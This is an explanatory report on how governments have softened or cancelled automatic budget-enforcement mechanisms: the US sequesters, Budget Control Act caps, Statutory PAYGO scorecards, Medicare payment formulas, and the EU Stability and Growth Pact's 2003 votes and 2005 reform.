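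Uncertainty made the work harder. Most agencies had started planning in 2012 without knowing whether the cuts would happen or how large they would be. Nobody had carried out a sequester for more than twenty years. Some agencies could not tell whether money withheld from their fee accounts was lost permanently or would return the following year. Recipients of federal housing grants for Native American communities waited several months for their full funding.

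GAO could not measure many of the sequester's effects. Schools, for example, get most of their money from states and localities, some of which were also cutting spending, so it was hard to tell which cuts had led to larger classes. For Medicare, GAO could not separate the effects of the 2% reduction from those of other payment changes, or of any steps hospitals and doctors took to offset the reduction.

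### Six days of air traffic furloughs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, had to cut about $636 million. Of that, $486 million came from its operations account, which pays the controllers and spent about 71% of its money on salaries and benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)* explains that grants for airport construction were exempt and that the FAA read the law as requiring proportionate cuts everywhere else. In February, Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, warned congressional leaders that controllers would be furloughed and flights disrupted.

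After talks with the controllers' union, the FAA told every controller, however busy their facility, to take one unpaid day in each two-week pay period, which could have meant 11 days by the end of September. The furloughs began on Sunday 21 April. With fewer staff, controllers left more space between aircraft for safety, so airports could handle fewer planes. Delays were worst around New York, and passengers also noticed them at Dallas-Fort Worth, Las Vegas, Chicago and Tampa. Sanford Bishop, a Georgia Democrat, counted 8,804 delays across the country from Sunday to Wednesday, against 2,795 in the same days of the previous week. The Congressional Research Service gave a more modest estimate, that the staff shortage affected 3% to 4% of flights.

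Congress acted before the week was over. On Wednesday 24 April, FAA administrator Michael Huerta explained the cuts to a House subcommittee. On Thursday the Senate passed the Reducing Flight Delays Act without a recorded vote. On Friday the House passed an identical bill by 361 to 41, using a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. On Saturday 27 April the FAA suspended all furloughs, four days before Obama signed the bill on 1 May.

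The act let the transportation secretary move up to $253 million into the operations account from airport grants or any other FAA account. It added no money. Ed Pastor, the Arizona Democrat who managed the debate for his party, supported the bill but told the House that it "does not eliminate a penny" of the FAA's cut. The sequester had exempted airport grants, so Congress was now letting the FAA take money from an exempt programme to restore one that was not exempt. The Congressional Research Service warned that the FAA might have to stop or reduce its discretionary airport grants for the rest of the year, and individual airports could lose part of the money a formula guaranteed them.

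Some Republicans thought the furloughs were unnecessary. Richard Hudson of North Carolina said the FAA was receiving $15.9 billion after the sequester, more than the $15.1 billion it had requested, and concluded that it wanted the cuts to hurt. The figures in the Congressional Research Service's report only partly support him. The FAA had $15.9 billion before the sequester and about $15.3 billion afterwards. That was still slightly above its request, but only because Congress had given airport grants over $900 million more than the FAA wanted. The operations account was about $570 million below its request, and the FAA couldn't use the grant money to pay controllers until Congress changed the law.

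The debate also covered 149 contractor-run control towers at smaller airports. The FAA had planned to close them, but a lawsuit had kept them open. The bill did not mention the towers, but members from both parties stated in the record that they expected the transferred money to keep them open.

Hoyer voted against the bill because it helped only one group. He listed others, including 70,000 children who would lose places in Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, and old people who would miss 4 million delivered meals, and said after each that the bill had nothing for them. Some of his estimates were too high. He expected 125,000 fewer rental vouchers, while housing authorities later reported to GAO a drop of about 41,000 households. Congress passed no special law that spring for the families who did lose rental aid.

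### Raising the caps two years at a time

From fiscal 2014, mandatory programmes still faced a yearly sequester, but for discretionary spending OMB instead lowered each year's caps by about $91 billion. Congress could then decide which programmes to cut, and an across-the-board cut would follow only if Congress broke the lower caps. The 2013 sequester was the last to reach discretionary programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019).

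Congress avoided most of the pressure by passing four laws that each raised the caps for two years. Gullo's February 2019 testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, *Discretionary Appropriations Under the Budget Control Act*, gives CBO's figures for the first three. The Congressional Research Service's *Increasing the BCA Spending Limits* collects the savings that CBO credited to the other provisions of those laws. For the fourth, HFMA, an association of hospital finance staff, repeats a press report that put the offsets at $77.4 billion in *Medicare sequester extended as part of debt ceiling deal*.

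| Law | Rise in the first year's cap | Rise in the second year's cap | Total rise | Other savings in the law, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 | $45bn (fiscal 2014) | $18bn (fiscal 2015) | $63bn | about $85bn |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 | $50bn (fiscal 2016) | $30bn (fiscal 2017) | $80bn | about $80bn |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 | $143bn (fiscal 2018) | $153bn (fiscal 2019) | $296bn | about $38bn |
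| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019 | $168bn (fiscal 2020) | $153bn (fiscal 2021) | $321bn | about $77bn |

The first two laws relaxed the automatic reductions without removing them. The 2013 law restored about half of the reduction for 2014 and a fifth for 2015. Both laws offset their costs on paper, although the new spending came within a few years and some of the savings came close to a decade later. The 2018 law went further and set the fiscal 2018 cap at $1,208 billion, $52 billion above the cap the 2011 act had set before any automatic reduction. Its other provisions offset about an eighth of the increase, and those of the 2019 law offset about a quarter.

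In practice, raising the caps took 60 votes in the Senate, so both parties had to gain something. The 2013 and 2015 laws raised the defence and non-defence caps by equal amounts, while defence received 56% of the 2018 increase. Congress passed each of the first three laws after the first fiscal year it covered had begun, so agencies were already spending without knowing their limits for the year.

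One of the offsets in the 2013 law reduced yearly cost-of-living increases for military retirees under 62. In February 2014, Congress restored the full increases for everyone who had joined the armed forces before 2014, and in the same law extended the mandatory sequester by another year.

### Nearly $2 trillion outside the caps

Congress could also spend more without amending the caps. The caps still rose to cover spending labeled as an emergency, as they had in 1991, and the 2011 act gave the same unlimited treatment to "overseas contingency operations" (mainly the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan). The act did not strictly define these operations.

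The Congressional Research Service's *Were the Discretionary Spending Caps Effective?* (2023) puts spending outside the caps at nearly $2 trillion over ten years. Emergencies accounted for about $920 billion, more than half of it in fiscal 2020 during the pandemic. Overseas operations accounted for about $880 billion, and disaster relief for $104 billion. The rest went to fighting wildfires, the 2020 census, and efforts against fraud and error in benefit programmes.

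Much of the war money paid for things that had little to do with a particular war. CBO estimated that since 2012 about $50 billion a year, almost 60% of all contingency spending, had gone to lasting activities that the Defense Department could have put in its regular budget. At the State Department and other foreign affairs agencies, war money mostly replaced regular funding, which made room under the non-defence cap for unrelated programmes. In the Korean and Vietnam wars, the Defense Department's regular budget had covered almost all of the cost.

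These adjustments allowed more spending than the votes to raise the caps did, at least until 2019. By Gullo's count, appropriations for fiscal 2012 to 2019 exceeded the automatically reduced caps by $1.4 trillion, not counting the 2013 sequester. Laws that changed the caps accounted for $427 billion of the excess, and $984 billion came from labels that the 2011 act itself allowed.

### Did the caps restrain spending anyway?

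The Budget Control Act's caps arguably held spending down. In January 2011, before the act, CBO projected discretionary outlays assuming that most of this spending would grow with inflation. Actual outlays were below that projection in every year from fiscal 2012 to 2019, but exceeded it in 2020 and 2021, largely because of the pandemic. After inflation, discretionary outlays fell by 17% between 2011 and 2018, with defence down 21% and other spending down 12%.

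Gullo gave two other reasons for much of that fall. The United States withdrew almost all its troops from Iraq, and spending from the 2009 stimulus law declined. A projection that carries 2011 war costs forward with inflation will look too high once the war winds down, with or without caps.

Spending subject to the caps, which excludes war and emergency funding, is a better test. It was $1,043 billion in fiscal 2012, $988 billion in 2013 after the sequester, and $1,014 billion in 2015. By 2017 the cap was $1,070 billion, less than 3% above the 2012 level and well behind inflation. Moving regular defence costs into the war account explains some of this restraint, but probably not all of it. The caps seem to have held ordinary spending down until 2017, even though Congress had loosened them twice. They restrained spending much less after the 2018 law, which raised the limit by 13% in a single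 year.

Supporters also credit the caps with making Congress and the president negotiate overall spending levels two years at a time, which gave agencies more warning. Critics reply that the caps covered only about 30% of federal spending and encouraged legislators to move programmes into the mandatory budget, where no cap applied.

### The cut that lasted

Konigsberg (2019) points out in *The Annual Sequester of Mandatory Spending through FY2029* that Congress partly or fully reversed the cap reductions, while the government carried out the cut to mandatory programmes in full every year.

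OMB still had to calculate the cap reductions that Congress had cancelled, because the formula for the mandatory cut depended on them. For fiscal 2021 the required non-defence cut was $54.7 billion. OMB first cut $808.8 billion of Medicare spending by 2%, the limit for that programme, which saved $16.2 billion. The remaining $38.5 billion was spread over $670.4 billion of other spending, a cut of about 5.7%. Without the Medicare limit, a uniform cut would have been about 3.7%. Congress had already replaced the lower caps for that year, so discretionary programmes avoided their share of the cut, but other mandatory programmes were still cut by 5.7%, the same rate as if discretionary programmes had been cut too.

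Medicare accounts for about two thirds of the total cut in a normal year because it is so large. Its 2% reduction applies to payments to hospitals, doctors and private insurers, and the American Hospital Association's *Medicare Sequestration Payment Reductions* dates it from care provided on or after 1 April 2013. About three quarters of all mandatory spending is exempt.

Congress suspended the Medicare cut during the pandemic. The CARES Act, the main relief law of March 2020, lifted it from 1 May to the end of that year, and three later laws kept it off until 31 March 2022, so hospitals and doctors were free of it for 23 months. It came back at 1% for three months and at the full 2% on 1 July 2022. The CARES Act also extended the whole mandatory sequester, including the Medicare cut, by a year, to fiscal 2030.

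That extension was one of ten since 2013. The original cuts were due to end in fiscal 2021. Because the later cuts were not yet in law, CBO could count each added year as a saving, and Congress used those savings to offset higher caps and other costs. The 2013 law, for example, raised spending in 2014 and 2015 and helped pay for it with sequesters in 2022 and 2023. The 2014 law on military pensions and the 2021 infrastructure law also extended the cuts. Legislators who might otherwise have cancelled the sequester now have a reason to keep it, because repeal would mean finding other savings or accepting larger deficits.

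Congress also adjusted the timing of Medicare cuts, probably to make the savings look larger. According to Mondaq's *Medicare Sequestration Extended Through FY 2029 Under New Budget Law* (2019), the 2019 law doubled the last year's cut to 4% for six months and dropped it to zero for the next six. Each year's cut normally runs from April to March, so only its first half falls within the fiscal year that ends in September. Doubling the cut in that half put a full year's savings inside the ten-year period that CBO counts. Congress has made several such changes and has routinely returned to a flat 2% cut before they took effect.

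On 3 April 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the sequester for fiscal 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 Mandatory Spending Sequester* (2026) reports OMB's estimate that it will cut $38.2 billion from 260 accounts, more than twice the first year's mandatory cut of about $17 billion. Medicare and a few small health programmes account for $27.4 billion of this. The rates are 8.3% for defence accounts, 2% for Medicare and 5.7% for most others. The actual saving will be somewhat smaller, because money withheld from certain trust funds and fee accounts becomes available again the following year. Most of the cuts began on 1 October 2026, and Medicare's next round starts on 1 April 2027. Under current law the sequester continues through fiscal 2032, when rates will be lower for most programmes. For Medicare alone, it continues five months longer.

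## How has Congress cancelled automatic cuts before they began?

The yearly cut to mandatory programmes has run since 2013 because it takes effect unless Congress stops it. The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go (PAYGO) Act of 2010 covers many of the same programmes but has never triggered a cut. It requires a sequester whenever new tax and benefit laws, taken together, add to the deficit. Congress has passed many such laws since then, but it has avoided every sequester by keeping their costs off the PAYGO scorecard, or by postponing or erasing the balance before OMB had to act on it.

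### Two scorecards and one yearly test

President Obama signed the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act on 12 February 2010 as part of a bill raising the debt limit. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings had also been part of a debt-limit bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010*, the Senate added the rule by 60 votes to 40, with 60 needed. The act has no expiry date.

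OMB keeps two running counts of what new laws cost, called scorecards, one over five years and the other over ten. It divides a law's total cost over each period by five or ten and enters that average in every year of the scorecard, rather than each year's actual cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) gives the example of laws that cost $10 billion over five years and $40 billion over ten. OMB would enter $2 billion in each year of the five-year scorecard and $4 billion in each year of the ten-year one.

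After Congress ends its yearly session, OMB checks each scorecard's entry for the fiscal year that began the previous October. If either shows a net cost, called a debit, the president must order a sequester within 14 working days. The sequester must offset the larger debit, so in the example it would be $4 billion, even if the laws cost nothing in their first year. Another $4 billion sequester would be required in each later year that the entries remained, unless Congress passed offsetting savings.

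The act does not count the cost of anything Congress labels an emergency. Until the end of 2011, it also did not count the cost of extending four existing policies, including tax cuts for middle-income families and Medicare's payments to doctors. These exemptions covered some of the most expensive laws Congress was about to pass.

### 82 exemptions and five erased balances

According to a September 2026 count by the Congressional Research Service, Congress kept all or part of the budget effects of 82 laws off the scorecards between 2010 and 2025. OMB later found that seven of these laws had no effects to exclude. Five laws erased balances that OMB had already entered on the scorecards. No president has ordered a sequester under the act.

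| 2010 to 2025 | Five-year scorecard | Ten-year scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Costs never entered | $7.19 trillion | $10.22 trillion |
| Balances erased | $4.88 trillion | $6.85 trillion |
| Total | $12.07 trillion | $17.07 trillion |

The two columns cover the same laws over different periods, so adding them would double-count some amounts. For example, a tax cut that costs $1 trillion in its first five years appears in both.

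The totals also do not show how much the rule would have saved if Congress had obeyed it. Legislators facing a real sequester might have passed smaller laws or paid for them, and the act's exemptions would have kept many of the cuts far below the debits. The totals are net of some savings, such as the $71.5 billion that a 2015 highway law would have put on the ten-year scorecard.

Five laws account for about four fifths of the costs that Congress kept off the ten-year scorecard. The largest share, $3.9 trillion, comes from the American Taxpayer Relief Act, which delayed the 2013 sequester by two months and made most of the expiring tax cuts of the early 2000s permanent.

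The erased balances grew quickly.

| Law that erased the balances | Five-year scorecard | Ten-year scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 | $1.7bn of savings | $55.2bn of savings |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019 | $7.7bn | $7.7bn |
| Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021 | $19.5bn | $39.9bn |
| American Relief Act, 2025 (passed December 2024) | $2,209bn | $2,416bn |
| Funding act of November 2025 | $2,646bn | $4,440bn |

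The 2018 law removed savings that later laws could have used as credit. The other laws removed costs, and the last two account for nearly all of the money.

### Why a tax law needs a second law to protect it

Most laws that add to the deficit can exempt themselves from PAYGO, usually with one sentence telling OMB not to count their effects. Reconciliation bills are harder to exempt because the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions in them that do not change spending or revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (2025) explains that a PAYGO exemption could break this rule, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The majority party can pass a reconciliation bill without the minority, but it then has to protect the bill from PAYGO in a separate law, which the minority can usually block under the ordinary rules.

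The tax law signed on 22 December 2017 was expected to add $1.46 trillion to deficits over ten years. A stopgap funding law signed the same day barred OMB from counting that increase toward automatic cuts.

Congress took longer to cancel the cuts that the American Rescue Plan, the pandemic relief law of March 2021, would have triggered. CBO expected the law to add about $1.9 trillion to deficits by 2030. In December 2021 Congress moved the debits for 2022 onto the 2023 scorecards. A year later it moved the debits for 2023 and 2024 to 2025. In December 2024, almost four years after passing the law, it cancelled the cuts by setting the scorecard balances to zero.

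### The $529 billion debit of 2025

In July 2025 Republicans in Congress passed a reconciliation act that extended the 2017 tax cuts and changed many spending programmes. Four senior Democrats asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) what PAYGO would require. *CBO's Estimates of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) estimates that the reconciliation act would raise deficits by $2.1 trillion through 2029 and $3.4 trillion through 2034, yearly averages of $415 billion and $339 billion. Without further legislation, PAYGO would therefore require the president to order $415 billion of cuts for fiscal 2026.

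There was too little spending available to cut to meet the requirement. The 4% limit kept Medicare cuts to about $45 billion, and after the usual exemptions CBO found only about $120 billion in all other mandatory accounts. Cancelling all of that $120 billion would have brought the total to about $165 billion, less than half the required amount. CBO expected a similar shortfall in every year to 2034.

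The Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) gives yearly debits of $529 billion on the five-year scorecard and $444 billion on the ten-year one. OMB's count was higher than CBO's. CBO had expected a difference because OMB's scorecards run a year later than the period CBO had estimated. OMB also counts the session's other laws. These reasons may not explain the whole gap, since the added year would have to cost about $1 trillion to account for the ten-year difference. OMB may also have estimated some costs differently.

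Estimates of the cut that would actually have been made also vary, though by less. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, published two. Its *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* uses CBO's figures to estimate $165 billion. Its *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*, written after OMB had published its debits, gives "up to $200 billion" without a breakdown. Both estimates are below the $415 billion and $529 billion the rule required because exemptions limited what could be cut.

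These exemptions weaken the threat by limiting how much can be cut. By CBO's figures, a debit of $165 billion would have been enough to empty every unprotected account outside Medicare, so Congress could have borrowed another $250 billion a year without increasing that year's cut. But the cut would still have been far deeper than the 2013 sequester, which took 5.1% from most of these programmes, and few members of either party could have defended it.

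Congress removed the debits on 12 November 2025 in the act that ended a government shutdown. One clause set "the balances on the PAYGO scorecards" to zero at the end of the session for deciding whether a sequester was necessary. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, proposed an amendment to remove the clause, but House leaders did not schedule a vote. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget argued that Congress could have paid for a one-year reprieve, for example by restoring a 39.6% tax rate on income above $1 million.

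In January 2026 OMB reported that neither scorecard showed a debit, so no order was due. In a footnote it objected to the way the act measures costs. The administration counted the July law as a saving of $1.4 trillion compared with a future in which the 2017 tax cuts continued. Although the administration had a strong interest in a different number, the act prescribed the baseline, so OMB entered the debits the act called for and Congress had to remove the balance by legislation.

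A fiscal 2026 spending law again kept its own effects off both pay-as-you-go scorecards (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June, the Office of Management and Budget's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* showed zero balances on both, with no sequester pending.

### What the first PAYGO rule restrained

The 2010 act revived a rule that Congress had adopted in the 1990 budget agreement and ended in 2002. The earlier version had one scorecard, on which OMB entered each law's estimated effect year by year. That version has a better record than the 2010 one, at least until 1999.

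The Congressional Research Service's *The Statutory PAYGO Process for Budget Enforcement* covers all twelve of OMB's final reports, for fiscal 1992 to 2003. In the first nine, the balance used for the test was a small net saving, averaging $2.1 billion. Congress kept some costs out, including $5.7 billion of emergency unemployment benefits in 1993, but it also made the rule stricter. Through three laws in 1993, 1996 and 1997, it required OMB to remove or ignore about $626 billion of savings, most of it from the 1993 deficit reduction act. Otherwise, later legislators could have spent those savings on tax cuts or new benefits without breaking the rule.

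From 1991 to 1998, each year's major laws either saved money over five years or cost less than $5 billion. From 1999 to 2002, each year's major laws cost between $29 billion and $435 billion over five years. All twelve laws that cost more than $5 billion passed in 1999 or later, after the budget had moved into surplus.

It is hard to tell how much of the early restraint came from the rule, because the same Congresses were already trying to reduce the deficit and the rule was written to protect deals they had made. The 1999 tax cut provides some more direct evidence. House Republicans included a clause telling OMB not to count the bill's cost, but the Senate dropped it because supporters lacked the 60 votes needed to keep it. President Bill Clinton then vetoed the bill, partly because it would have led to a sequester. The rule gave him an extra argument against the bill, even in a year of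 surplus.

By then Congress had also started to remove costs from the scorecard. It kept $15.2 billion off in a spending law that November, and a year later it reset the fiscal 2001 balance. The 2001 tax cut, which cost $403 billion over five years, pushed the next balance to $130.3 billion. OMB could have recovered at most $33.3 billion of that through a sequester. Congress set the balance to zero in a defence spending law.

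Congress did not use the escape clause for recessions during these years. CBO issued the required low-growth reports three times in 1991, then in October 2001 and January 2002. Each report allowed the Senate to vote on suspending the budget rules, and it refused all five times. By the last refusal, Congress had less need for a suspension because it had already erased the fiscal 2002 PAYGO balance. Senators who would not suspend the rules openly had let a clause in the defence law cancel the largest sequester PAYGO had yet required.

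The balance for fiscal 2003 was $127.4 billion, of which OMB thought it could cut about $31 billion. This time Congress passed a bill that did nothing but set the balances to zero for every year through 2006, removing $559.7 billion in costs. Dennis Moore, a Kansas Democrat, proposed keeping the later balances unless the president submitted a balanced budget, but the House rejected this by 201 votes to 187. It then passed the bill 366 to 19, and the Senate agreed the next day without a recorded vote. President George W. Bush signed it on 2 December 2002, and the law in effect ended the rule.

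### Medicare's formula for paying doctors

Congress had also written automatic cuts into Medicare. The Sustainable Growth Rate formula, adopted in 1997, tied doctors' fees partly to economic growth. If spending on doctors' services exceeded a target, their fees were supposed to fall the next year.

Medicare's formula for doctors' fees cut them once, by about 5% in 2002. Congress overrode every later cut until it repealed the formula in 2015. The formula compared total spending over many years with a cumulative target, so overriding a cut left the excess spending in place and made a larger cut likely later. This made each override harder to refuse than the last. By 2010 the scheduled cuts exceeded 20%, and doctors warned that they would stop taking Medicare patients.

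In 2010 Congress passed five laws to delay cuts to Medicare's payments to doctors, some for only a month or two. The PAYGO exemption for existing policies kept about $25 billion of the laws' cost off the five-year scorecard. In 2009 the House had exempted replacing the payment formula from its own budget rules, then attached the text of the PAYGO act to a bill that would have replaced the formula with higher payments. Congress repealed the formula in 2015, at an expected cost of $142 billion over ten years, and kept that off the scorecards too.

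The replacement law set small, fixed yearly changes in fees, but this has not stopped the overrides. Medicare must still offset the cost of most changes to its fee schedule, which can push rates down (*Medicare Physician Payments*, a guide from the health research organisation KFF). Congress has added temporary money nearly every year since 2021. The July 2025 law raised fees by 2.5% for 2026 only. Unless Congress adds more, most doctors' rates will fall by an average of 2.31% in 2027, almost entirely because that increase expires. In *Why Congress can't avoid Medicare cuts to docs*, Bettelheim (September 2026) wrote that an overhaul could end these "perennial doc fixes".

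### A board that Congress abolished before it acted

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, created a stronger mechanism, the Independent Payment Advisory Board. If Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending per patient would grow faster than a set target, the board's 15 appointed experts had to propose savings. The health secretary would carry out the proposals unless Congress passed a substitute that saved as much, so a simple delay would not have stopped the cuts.

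The Independent Payment Advisory Board never had to propose cuts, because Medicare spending growth stayed below the target that would have required them. Neither Obama nor Trump appointed any members. Opponents in both parties disliked giving unelected officials power over Medicare, and some called the board a rationing panel, although the law barred it from rationing care. Congress repealed it in the Bipartisan Budget Act of February 2018, the same law that cleared the PAYGO scorecards.

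That repeal is weak evidence of how Congress would have behaved when cuts came due, because none had. No savings were scheduled that year, so nobody lost anything when Congress abolished the board, but the repeal removed a procedure designed to be hard to override.

### Overrides inside must-pass bills

Of the 82 laws in the Congressional Research Service's list of PAYGO exemptions, 37 were regular, stopgap or supplemental funding acts. None of the 16 laws from 2010 to 2013 was a funding act, but 16 of the 18 since the start of 2022 have been. Many of these recent exemptions covered small sums, such as the cost of extending health programmes for a few months. Most of the largest exemptions were in tax and pandemic relief laws.

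Each of the five laws that erased balances either funded the government or lifted the debt limit. Under the earlier rule, two of the three laws that prevented an immediate sequester were spending bills passed late in the session.

Legislators do not always need political cover, as the 366 to 19 vote of 2002 shows. A funding bill also spares members a separate vote on the override. Anyone who wanted to keep the 2025 sequester had to vote against reopening the government. The funding deadline also helps the majority party after a reconciliation law, because funding the government requires minority votes and the PAYGO clause can be included in the same bill.

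Funding runs out again on 11 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), and Congress may also use the next funding bill to address expiring health programmes and taxes. It could deal with any new PAYGO debit in the same bill. In May, two Senate committees published a draft reconciliation bill that would add $72 billion to deficits over ten years, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Scores FY 2026 Reconciliation at $72 Billion*. If that bill became law, Congress would again need a second law to keep its cost off the PAYGO scorecards.

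## How did EU governments set aside the limits of the Stability and Growth Pact?

EU finance ministers vote on whether to enforce the limits behind the Stability and Growth Pact, and in November 2003 they refused to take the next step against France and Germany. The limits themselves are in the EU treaties, so changing them takes the agreement of every member state, whereas Congress can cancel an American trigger by passing another law. The EU has rewritten the enforcement rules three times since that vote, in 2005, 2011 and 2024. No country has ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

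### From a 3% limit to a fine

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which prepared the way for the euro, set two limits. A government's yearly deficit should stay within 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), and its debt should stay within 60% of GDP or be falling towards that level at a satisfactory pace. The two limits are consistent if GDP, including inflation, grows by about 5% a year, because a country that owes 60% of GDP and borrows 3% each year then keeps its debt at roughly 60%.

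The pact, agreed in 1997, added deadlines to the treaty's excessive deficit procedure. *Commission v Council* (2004), the European Court of Justice's judgment on the events of 2003, describes the procedure's stages at that time.

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors each country's budget and alerts the Council, which for this purpose consists of the member states' finance ministers.
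2. The Council decides whether the deficit is excessive. If it is, the Council recommends a date for correcting it and gives the country up to four months to act.
3. If the country does too little, the Council formally establishes that it has taken no effective action.
4. The Council gives the country notice to reduce its deficit by a stated amount within a time limit.
5. If the country still fails to comply, the Council can demand a deposit that earns no interest, or impose a fine.

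Only countries that use the euro can receive a notice or a fine.

After the first stage, the Commission could only recommend, and the Council had to vote. The Council needed two thirds of the votes to find that a country had not taken effective action, to give it notice or to impose sanctions. Larger countries had more votes, and the country concerned could not vote. Countries outside the euro could not vote on a notice. The Council could also alter a recommendation by the same majority.

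The 1997 rules set the deposit at 0.2% of GDP plus a tenth of the amount by which the deficit exceeded 3%, up to a total of 0.5%. A country with a deficit of 4% would have had to deposit 0.3% of GDP, or €6 billion for an economy of €2 trillion. After two years the deposit would normally become a fine.

The governments that agreed the pact wanted these sanctions to be almost certain. They invited the Council to impose them every time a euro country failed to act, and the regulation used the word "shall". But this duty applied only once the Council had voted for each earlier stage. The European procedure, like the American fallback of 1986, therefore stopped unless politicians voted to continue it.

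### The votes of 25 November 2003

Germany had been the pact's main advocate in the 1990s. In January 2003 the Council found Germany's deficit excessive and gave the country until 21 May to act. The procedure paused when the first German measures seemed adequate. In June the Council also found France's deficit excessive and told France to correct it by 2004.

On 8 October the Commission recommended that the Council find that France had taken no effective action. Two weeks later it recommended a formal notice giving France until 2005 to correct its excessive deficit, a year longer than the Council had allowed in June. France would have to cut the deficit by 1% of GDP in 2004, after adjusting for the state of the economy. Euro ministers postponed the decision to 25 November, and only the Netherlands, Austria and Finland opposed the delay, according to Agence Europe's *Postponement until 25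 November of decision on French excessive deficit* (2003). On 18 November the Commission made the same two recommendations for Germany, with a cut of 0.8% of GDP in 2004 and the same 2005 deadline.

According to a US diplomatic cable published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, eight countries supported the finding of no effective action: Denmark, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Austria, the Netherlands, Finland and Greece. The six that used the euro also voted for the notices. Both proposals fell well short of a two-thirds majority.

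Ministers then adopted their own text, called Council conclusions, for each country. According to RFE/RL (2003), Italian finance minister Giulio Tremonti told reporters that only the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Spain had opposed the compromise. Applying the voting weights of the time to the two lists gives the following totals, which are the same for the French and German cases.

| Decision | Votes in favour | Votes needed | Votes available |
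|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of no effective action | 37 | 52 | 77 |
| Formal notice | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Council conclusions | 40 | 40 | 60 |

If both lists are right, the conclusions passed with exactly the votes they needed. Belgium and Greece had supported the Commission's recommendations and then supported the compromise, which would have failed without the support of both. France and Germany could vote on each other's case, but this did not decide the result. Even with both excluded, the notice would have had only 30 of 50 votes, four short of two thirds.

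In the conclusions, the Council welcomed each country's public promise to bring its deficit below 3% by 2005 and made its own recommendations for doing so. It "decided not to act, at this point in time" on the notice and agreed to hold the procedure "in abeyance for the time being", meaning paused but still open. It would reconsider if a country broke its promise.

The Commission and the ministers therefore agreed on the final year, but they differed on how fast the deficits should fall before then and, above all, on whether France and Germany would be under a formal notice, the last stage before sanctions. Tremonti called the disagreement one of procedure, not substance. Pedro Solbes, the commissioner for monetary affairs, replied that only a system of rules could ensure equal treatment. In its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* (2003), the European Central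 Bank took the view that the Commission's recommendations had already stretched the rules as far as possible. The Mail & Guardian reported that Gordon Brown, the British finance minister, was pleased with the outcome and said the pact should remain a matter between governments.

### What the Court annulled

The Commission sued the Council in January 2004, asking the European Court of Justice to annul both the Council's failure to adopt the Commission's recommendations and the conclusions the Council had adopted instead. The Court ruled on 13 July 2004.

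The Court rejected the first request as inadmissible because the Council takes no decision when a recommendation fails to win the required majority, so there is nothing to annul. The pact's deadlines didn't change this, because the Council could still adopt the recommendation after they had passed. The Court pointed out that the Commission could instead bring an action for failure to act.

The Court accepted the second request and annulled two parts of the conclusions:

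- The decision to hold the procedures in abeyance was unlawful because the regulation allowed this only if a country was complying with the Council's recommendations or notice. The Council had instead made the pause depend on promises from France and Germany, and so had restricted its own power to act.
- The decision to change the earlier recommendations, including the deadlines, was unlawful because the Council could do so only after a new recommendation from the Commission. It had also used the wrong voting rule, since only euro countries had taken part.

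The Council had argued that the conclusions were a political text without legal effect, and that its failure to adopt the recommendations had paused the procedures anyway. The Court agreed that a failed vote can stall a procedure in practice, and found nothing unlawful in that. It expressly declined to say whether the Council could be obliged to give notice to a country that persistently ignored its recommendations.

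Each side could therefore claim part of the result. The Commission won the annulment of the conclusions and a ruling that ministers could not invent their own procedure. The Council could still disagree with the Commission, and the Court confirmed that responsibility for budget discipline lay essentially with ministers. The Netherlands, which had voted against the compromise and by then chaired Council meetings, welcomed the clarity, according to The Irish Times' *EU court annuls decision to suspend budget pact*. An economist at the bank Dresdner Kleinwort Wasserstein called the ruling a "very hollow victory" for the Commission, because the chance of a fine was still negligible.

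Dutzler and Hable (2005) criticised the Court in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* for avoiding the hardest question, whether sanctions could ever go ahead against the Council's will. They thought the judgment had opened new loopholes for inaction. The economist's prediction proved correct. In December 2004 the Commission concluded that both countries were on course for 2005 and recommended no further steps.

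The conclusions overrode the pact, which did not allow ministers to suspend the procedure on the basis of a promise. The Court annulled the conclusions, but its ruling did not restart the procedure, because only the ministers who had stopped it could do so.

### The 2005 reform

The Commission reopened the debate on the rules in September 2004, and governments agreed on a reform in March 2005. They kept the limits of 3% and 60% and gave themselves more time at each stage.

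| Stage | 1997 rules | 2005 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the country to act on the Council's recommendation | 4 months | 6 months |
| Time from the finding of no effective action to a notice | 1 month | 2 months |
| Time from the notice to sanctions | 2 months | 4 months |
| Whole process, from the reporting of the figures to sanctions | 10 months | 16 months |

EU governments also widened the grounds for leniency. Under the 1997 rules, the economy had to shrink by 2% in a year for a recession to count automatically as exceptional. After 2005, any year of falling output could qualify, as could a long period of very weak growth. The Commission also had to weigh other factors, such as public investment and the costs of European unification.

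The change closest to the events of 2003 allowed the Council, on the Commission's recommendation, to set a new deadline for a country that had taken the measures asked of it but was then thrown off course by an unexpected economic shock. In 2003 ministers had acted unlawfully when they claimed that weaker growth had made the Council's earlier deadlines out of date, although the Commission had not disputed the economic case for extending them. The reform gave them a lawful way to do so.

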